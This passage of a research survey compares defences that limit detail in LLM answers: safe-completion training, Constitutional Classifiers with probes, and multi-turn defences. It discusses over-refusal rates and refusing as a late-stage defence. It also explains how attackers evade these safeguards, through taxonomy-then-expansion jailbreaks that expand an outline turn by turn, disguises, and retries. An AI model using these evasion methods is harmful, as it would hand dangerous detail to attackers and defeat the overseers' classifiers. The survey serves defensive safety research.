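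In the second stage, one grader scores the answer's safety, *s*, and another its helpfulness, *h*, both from 0 to 1. The model's reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*.

A severe violation of the policy makes *s* zero, so helpfulness cannot compensate for it. An answer can get a high *h* by doing what the user asked or by offering something else that serves the user's goals. The invented scores below show the effect when a player asks where the prize is.

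| Answer | *h* | *s* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact place | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| One feature of the place | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| How to interpret the published clues | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour, which had been based on whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing. The policy is now based on whether the answer provides "meaningful facilitation", which means that it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. For example, the model may describe how car thieves operate, but only as a broad overview of commonly known methods. Intent still matters when a user clearly states that they intend to cause harm, in which case the model should refuse to give even general information.

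Yuan and colleagues built two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The two versions were about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts, except that the safe-completion version was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activity.

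Its safe answers were also more helpful on a scale from 1 to 4. The gain was small for harmless and dual-use prompts but more than a full point for malicious ones. However, a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety information scores 2, so adding safety information to a refusal is enough to gain a full point.

People who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The table also compares o3, which OpenAI trained to refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking.

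| Models compared | Training | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusal | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe completion | 90% | 56% |

The controlled pair is the better evidence, because o3 and GPT-5 differ in many other ways. This matters most in biology, which Yuan and colleagues tested with 620 prompts. GPT-5 Thinking gave fewer unsafe answers than o3, and 14.7 per cent of its unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made the biology answers more helpful but did not reduce how often they were unsafe. Some of GPT-5's advantage in biology may therefore come from its greater capability.

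### Whether the limit holds over later turns

A safe high-level answer is also an outline of its subject, and the user can ask about each entry. The model then has to apply the limit again to each one, and eventually to all of them together.

Yuan and colleagues don't measure this. Their graders can read the earlier conversation, but the published instructions tell them to score only the last answer's helpfulness and severity. The training reward likewise depends on the prompt and the final answer. If the rules allow the model to reveal one feature of the hiding place at a time, each of the five answers can earn full marks for safety, and the training rewards the model for giving away the location.

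A grader could instead score each answer by what the user would know after receiving it. With a limit of 6 bits, the first two features would earn full marks and the third would earn none, so the model would learn to get vaguer as the conversation went on. That would require training on whole conversations, and the model still couldn't count what the user had learned in other sessions.

Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, tested whether a limit in the first answer still holds after plain follow-up questions about medicines. They wrote 500 three-turn conversations, which physicians reviewed. In the first message, a user with a serious condition says they intend to treat it themselves and asks about medication. In two fixed follow-ups, the user pursues the same aim in other ways, such as by asking what dose people usually take. The researchers counted an answer as unsafe if it made the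 plan easier to carry out, for example by recommending a drug or giving a dose, even if it included a warning.

Across eight models, 26.4 per cent of first answers were unsafe, compared with 63.0 per cent of second and 53.1 per cent of third answers. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe answer, 61.4 per cent later contained an unsafe one. This rate ranged from 24.4 per cent for Grok 4.3 to 96.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In nearly 500 conversations, the third answer was safe again, but the user had already received unsafe advice in the second.

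GPT-4o labelled the answers and agreed with physicians on 94.3 per cent of a sample of 1,200, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain the result. The follow-ups did not adapt to the model's answers, and an attacker who adapted them would probably do better. However, the researchers turned off the models' reasoning modes where they could, which may have made the models less safe. The test also covers a subject where there are good reasons for models to give informative answers. It shows that individual later answers often cross a limit that the first answer stayed within, but it doesn't measure the harm from combining answers that are each acceptable on their own.

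High-level answers can be unsafe even in a single turn. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on harmless, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks. About 22 per cent of the answers to dual-use prompts addressed the requested topic only in general terms. A high share of these were unsafe, because an answer without instructions can still reveal how something works or where it is weak. Answers that replaced the request with a safer task and gave concrete help with it were unsafe much less often.

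This difference matters for outlines because a general overview of the risky task gives an attacker the headings they need, while expanding the headings of a changed task only gives details of that other task. The treasure-hunt assistant could offer to explain how last year's clues led to last year's hiding place, and then answer every follow-up in full. Uppaal and colleagues didn't test follow-ups. Models may also change the task mainly when a safe alternative is easy to find, which would exaggerate the advantage of changing it.

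### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic limits content with classifiers that supplement the answering model's own refusals. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but not helping someone purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes requests and answers for each category, then varies their language, phrasing and disguises. The researchers use these examples to train one classifier for requests and another for answers.

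After each token the model writes, the answer classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The system can therefore let an answer begin as an overview and stop it when it becomes too specific.

The researchers judged each attack by how much detail it obtained. For each of ten forbidden questions, they listed the points that a model without safety training typically supplied, then gave an attacker's answer credit for each point it contained. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the score of the answers from the model without safety training. About 183 active testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, and none of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, so it was unusable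 as a product.

A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, was much more practical. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent and slightly increased refusals. According to Anthropic, participants in a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak (a method that works on most forbidden questions in a subject) against this generation of classifiers.

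Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a complicated harmful process requires many answers. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. For ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten detailed answers is

0.6<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6 per cent. This supports limiting each entry of an outline even if the limit sometimes fails. However, the result depends on how often the attacker can try again. With three independent attempts at each step, the chance of at least one detailed answer per step rises to 93.6 per cent, and the chance of getting all ten rises to about 52 per cent. A provider therefore has to restrict retries as well as detail.

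### Reading each answer with its question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, whose "exchange classifier" reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. The researchers built it to stop both the disguised answers mentioned earlier and requests that attackers scatter through a longer text.

The final version has two stages. First, a linear probe, which is a very small classifier, reads the answering model's internal activity during every exchange. It sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines their scores:

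*z* = 0.55 *z*<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 *z*<sub>classifier</sub>.

Cunningham and colleagues designed the probe's training for exchanges that begin harmlessly. Each training exchange has one label, so a harmless opening counts as harmful if restricted content follows it. If two exchanges share an opening but only one becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards estimating a 50 per cent chance of harm for the opening. The researchers instead give the most weight to the passages that the probe scores as most suspicious, so it can rate the opening as harmless and still flag what comes later. They also average its scores over 16 tokens, which prevents one alarming word from stopping an answer. An operator would similarly want the probe to rate a harmless outline as harmless and still flag any harmful entries that follow.

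The table compares the versions. A serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost relative to first generation | Serious failures found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
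| Two-stage classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in cost is the clearest improvement. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because the testers found so few failures. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four, so finding only one could be partly luck. The researchers also changed the testers' rewards and half of the questions between trials. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks against the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. Nobody had found one against the final system when Anthropic published its results.

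The fall in refusals also looks smaller in this table than in Anthropic's announcement, which reports an 87 per cent drop from the original system. The announcement compares the final system's 0.05 per cent with the earlier paper's 0.38 per cent, which represents about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073 per cent for their own version of the first system, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The final system refused slightly more traffic than either of the two intermediate versions.

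Using a disguise to evade these classifiers can make the model's answers less accurate. In one test, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 per cent of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3 per cent when it had to use one disguise that attackers had found and 49 per cent when it had to use another. A taxonomy-then-expansion jailbreak needs no disguise, so it avoids this loss of accuracy.

The tests count answers that reach half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so they are weak evidence about several answers that each stay below that level. To measure how detail accumulates, a tester could use the same scoring method but credit each specific point once, wherever it appeared in the conversation, and compare the total with an unguarded model's answer to the direct request. In the treasure hunt example, each answer would score 20 per cent and the whole conversation would score 100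 per cent.

### Training on whole conversations

Miah, Anika and colleagues train the answering model to consider the whole conversation before it decides how much to disclose. Their August 2026 paper, *TRACE*, shares its name with the comparison of guard models described earlier but is a separate work. Before each answer, the model writes a short record in four steps:

1. It lists signs of manipulation from a set of 11, which includes gradual escalation and task splitting.
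2. It describes a harmless and a harmful reading of the user's aim, and scores the plausibility of each from 1 to 10.
3. It rates the risk of the conversation from 1 to 5.
4. It answers normally at a rating of 1 or 2, gives a limited answer at 3, and declines at 4 or 5.

The harmless reading stops the model from refusing as soon as a sensitive subject comes up. The researchers trained the model on 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 harmless ones on sensitive subjects. When a conversation calls for a limited answer, the training penalises a flat refusal as heavily as a harmful answer. This penalty is the part of the method closest to safe-completion training. The first training stage gives little guidance on where to set the limit, because its examples of limited answers are unedited answers from the original, unprotected models. The model has to learn the limit mostly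 from rewards in the second stage.

*SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a different design, called STREAM. It leaves the answering model unchanged and adds a small external monitor, trained on 2,177 conversations in which people labelled the malicious intent and severity of each turn. If the monitor detects a risk, it adds a warning to the user's latest message. The answering model then decides what to do, so STREAM doesn't itself limit the detail of answers.

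The table gives average attack success rates. Each team used its own attacks and judges, so a difference between TRACE and STREAM may come from the tests.

| Answering model | Defence | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TRACE | 74.9% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | TRACE | 77.0% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | STREAM | 83.3% | 40.7% |
| o4-mini | STREAM | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron Nano 8B | STREAM | 80.7% | 57.3% |

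TRACE reduced the success of all seven attacks, including two that the researchers had left out of training. STREAM's average does not show how widely its effect varied between attacks. On GPT-4.1, it cut one attack's success rate from 88 to 18 per cent but another's only from 100 to 90. Kuo and colleagues also counted an attack as successful only if the answer received the worst of ten harmfulness ratings, so they would count partial disclosures of the kind that add up over an outline as successful defences.

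TRACE's results on excessive refusals are good but limited. In single-prompt tests, the protected Llama model fully answered 93.3 per cent of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with 93.0 per cent before training. STAIR, the rival defence with the next-lowest attack success rate, answered only 53.1 per cent. The protected model also detected almost no signs of manipulation in longer harmless conversations, but those conversations apparently avoided sensitive subjects. A conversation in which a student works through toxicology topic by topic would be a harder test.

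Kuo and colleagues do not report testing for excessive refusals. With STREAM, GPT-4.1's score on a general knowledge exam fell from 91.3 to 87.2 per cent, which suggests that some warnings interfered with answers to harmless questions.

Under attack, TRACE answered normally in 97 per cent of first turns and refused in 76 per cent of seventh turns. It therefore stops late-stage attacks mostly by refusing rather than by giving limited answers. Refusing at that stage is too late if the earlier entries were already useful to the attacker.

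### The dispute over limits on detail

The main objection to limiting detail is that detail has no natural unit. A single number that completes a procedure may be more useful than a page of background. Some testers in Sharma and colleagues' study exploited this by producing answers that earned points through length. The researchers acknowledge that their scoring did not reliably separate harmless knowledge from information that gives real help. Their threshold also moves as models improve, because half the detail in a more capable model's answer may be more dangerous than half the detail in a weaker one's.

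A provider also cannot rely on banning instructions and allowing explanations. Uppaal and colleagues found that models stayed safe more consistently across all three versions of a task when users asked for a plan or procedure than when they asked for an explanation or help with a fault.

One reply is that information theory does provide a unit. The leakage measure of Glukhov and colleagues gives a page of irrelevant background a score of zero, but the measure has the practical limits described earlier. A rough substitute is a list of specific points for each forbidden question, like the one used in Anthropic's tests. Experts can write such lists for a few well-studied dangers, but probably not for every subject on which a chat model gives advice.

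Neither detail nor intent has a natural unit, and a model trained to refuse still has to draw a line somewhere. OpenAI's controlled comparison suggests that judging the answer leads to fewer mistakes on dual-use requests than judging the user. This supports limiting detail as an improvement on refusal training, although the limits remain imprecise.

The other half of the objection is that experts need the detail. A high-level answer is of little use to a virologist who could have written it. OpenAI's reviewers preferred the safe-completion answers, but OpenAI chose those reviewers for their record in general knowledge work, so their preference doesn't show that specialists would be satisfied.

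A system with a low average refusal rate can also refuse specialists often. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues report that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did. If scientific questions made up 1 per cent of traffic and received all of the final system's refusals, the system would refuse one in 20 of them.

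A model could let such users explain themselves. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) introduces a test of this with 5,970 simulated conversations, based on 398 questions that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. The simulated user clarifies that purpose in follow-up messages, and the test measures whether the model then provides the information the user needed.

But an attacker can type the same explanation. The explanation can help the model choose a more relevant safe answer, but it isn't enough to justify giving restricted detail. A provider needs something like the vetted access described earlier before releasing that detail. If a player says she is repairing the markers, the assistant could explain how to repaint one, but it would tell only verified maintenance staff which colour marks the prize.
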